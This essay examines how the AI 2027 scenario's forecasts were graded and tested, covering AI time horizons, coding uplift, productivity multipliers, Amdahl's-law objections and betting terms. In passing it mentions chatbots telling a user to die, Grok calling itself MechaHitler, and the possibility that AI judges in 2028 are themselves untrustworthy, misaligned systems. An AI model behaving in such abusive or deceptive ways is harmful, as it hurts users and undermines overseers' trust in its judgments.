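### Authors as their own examiners

One measure in the February grading was the growth of AI's time horizon, METR's term for the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success. It had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the team's 2025 model. But the graph that the team originally published contained an error, and the time horizon had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph. The graders deserve credit for reporting both figures. Readers in April 2025 saw the published curve, so they would be entitled to judge the team by the 0.66 figure.

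The lowest mark was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software work on AI. The team had overestimated it from the start. METR later ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so uplift had hardly risen when measured from the original starting point. When a critic in a discussion at Second Thoughts singled out the resulting figure of 17%, one of the graders replied that the team had mostly changed its mind about the level of uplift, not about how fast it was growing. If that is right, the low mark mostly reflects a bad estimate of uplift at the time of the forecast rather than a bad prediction of its growth.

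The graders had more discretion in scoring the descriptive predictions. The scenario had included a prediction that in ordinary use AIs would no longer do anything as extreme as in 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. Grok later called itself MechaHitler, but a footnote had excluded behaviour that users prompted, and the graders said it was unclear how far Grok's outburst should count. One reader asked how the team could grade the size of the leading company's lead without saying which company it thought was ahead. Another took the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently" to mean every day or week, and gave it a B or B-minus.

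In August the team said its biggest error was in forecasting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. It had relied on a survey, presumably the Gallup poll in which it had expected 4% of Americans to name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027. The survey showed no movement, but AI seemed to the team much more prominent than a year before, so it wondered whether it should have picked a different measure. A reader replied that he trusted the survey more than the team's impression, because its members mostly meet people who care about AI. One member agreed that, without other information, people should trust the measure the team had chosen beforehand.

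The team judged itself fairly harshly. It published a spreadsheet of its predictions, and in August it conceded that its section on mid-2026 looked more like a miss. China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than predicted. But the scoring would have been better with outside graders and a rule, fixed in April 2025, for combining the measures.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of outsiders' forecasts for the same year. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%, so AI 2027 was not alone in being too optimistic about it. Respondents underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while AI 2027's forecast of the leading company's revenue was only slightly too low. These comparisons are more informative than the pace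 for deciding whose forecasts to trust.

### Telling a late forecast from a wrong one

A pace figure assumes that events will follow the scenario and only the timing is wrong. Any pace above zero produces a date, as the last row of the table shows, so someone who regrades the scenario every six months can postpone its predictions indefinitely without ever rejecting it. The graders were aware of this problem, and their method includes checking whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they gave no rule for telling the two apart.

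One way the story could be wrong and not just late is if AI takes over programming and research does not speed up nearly as much as the authors expect. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* describes an objection of this kind from Steve Newman. The team had estimated that people would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence without AI's help, and that with AI's help it would take roughly a year, which Newman put at a 250-fold speed-up. If a fraction *f* of the work cannot go any faster, then by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the whole can speed up by at most

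1 / *f*

so a 250-fold gain is possible only if less than 0.4% of the work resists. Newman thought that there would be at least one such bottleneck. The team endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He said that AIs better than the best human researchers could do whatever people do, so the only serious bottleneck would be computing power, and critics have to argue about that directly.

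Events up to 2026 are little help in deciding between Newman and Greenblatt, because both would have expected AI to get better at programming. Suppose the events of 2025 and 2026 were 60% likely if an intelligence explosion is coming, and 50% likely if AI will just keep improving steadily. Someone who gave the explosion a 20% chance beforehand should now give it 23%. AI 2027 called April 2027 the last point at which its story feels anything like a robust prediction, and warned that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

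The grading also leaves out the danger that alarmed people about the scenario. In a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a LessWrong reader observed that the team could check benchmarks and revenue but could not grade a claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong". So, as in FRI's tournament, the scores measure forecasts of how fast AI improves, and people who agree on that can still disagree about how dangerous it is.

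The August update does contain something closer to a test. Kokotajlo thinks AI currently makes programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and that the amount by which this multiplier exceeds 1 doubles every five months. After *t* months, the multiplier is then

1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(*t*/5)

He expects the Automated Coder to arrive when the multiplier reaches about 20, which by this formula would take 21 months, until about May 2028. The multiplier should reach 3 by January 2027 and 5 by June 2027. If it were still 2 in the summer of 2027, a delay in the scenario would be a poor explanation.

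Nobody knows the present multiplier very well. A later METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own multiplier at 4 on average, which is probably too high. With the same doubling time, starting from 1.04 gives an Automated Coder in about April 2030, and starting from 4 gives one in September 2027. Until someone measures the multiplier better, both sides can say the trend supports them.

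Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating from uplift, revenue and METR's time horizons gave basically the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge in a footnote that they may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing beliefs. Lifland has the same data but still expects these milestones considerably later. When a reader complained that the two men's views had not converged, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Another reader thought the right time to worry would be when one of them began clearly outperforming the other on resolved forecasts.

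Since August the team's forecasts have also been conditional on AI advancing "as fast as is technically feasible". This is clearer than before, when some of the team already assumed this but the documentation implied the opposite. But if governments or companies slow the work down, the condition fails and nobody can hold the team to its dates.

### The 8 to 1 bet

When the scenario came out, its authors invited sceptics to bet against it. They found that most offers depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The authors will win if AI progresses at about half the scenario's pace or faster, so the bet sets a date after which their forecast counts as wrong rather than merely late.

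The researcher Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast Kokotajlo published in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If, as of April 2028, AI 2027 is at least as accurate as the earlier forecast, Kulveit pays $800. Otherwise he receives $100. He should therefore be more than 89% confident of winning, since his opponents need only an 11% chance to break even. The colleague who announced the bet thought even 11% was too optimistic, and wrote that "we're basically giving money away to Jan".

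Kulveit had set a high standard for the scenario. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his 2021 post, then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that America would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise he predicted in AI propaganda did not happen. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called the forecasts "frighteningly accurate". When Kokotajlo and Alexander appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo said that Alexander was overselling the post, and that it had got some things right and some wrong but held up pretty well overall (Patel, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*).

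Kokotajlo also told Patel that he had drafted a chapter on 2027 for the earlier forecast but deleted it, because AI was beginning to automate its own development in the story and he found this too uncertain. AI 2027 is mostly about that period, so Kulveit's bet is about the part that Kokotajlo once thought too hard to write. The events involving chips and Diplomacy came sooner than Kokotajlo had predicted, whereas the later errors were in the opposite direction.

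The judges will be some or all of Mowshowitz, Tetlock, a researcher named Daniel Eth, and the three best AIs of April 2028. If Kulveit loses because the scenario has come true, those AIs may be the untrustworthy kind it describes. The announced terms include no method for measuring accuracy. If events are still following the scenario at 75% of its pace in April 2028, the judges will have to decide how much to penalise a forecast that is right in outline but about a year late.
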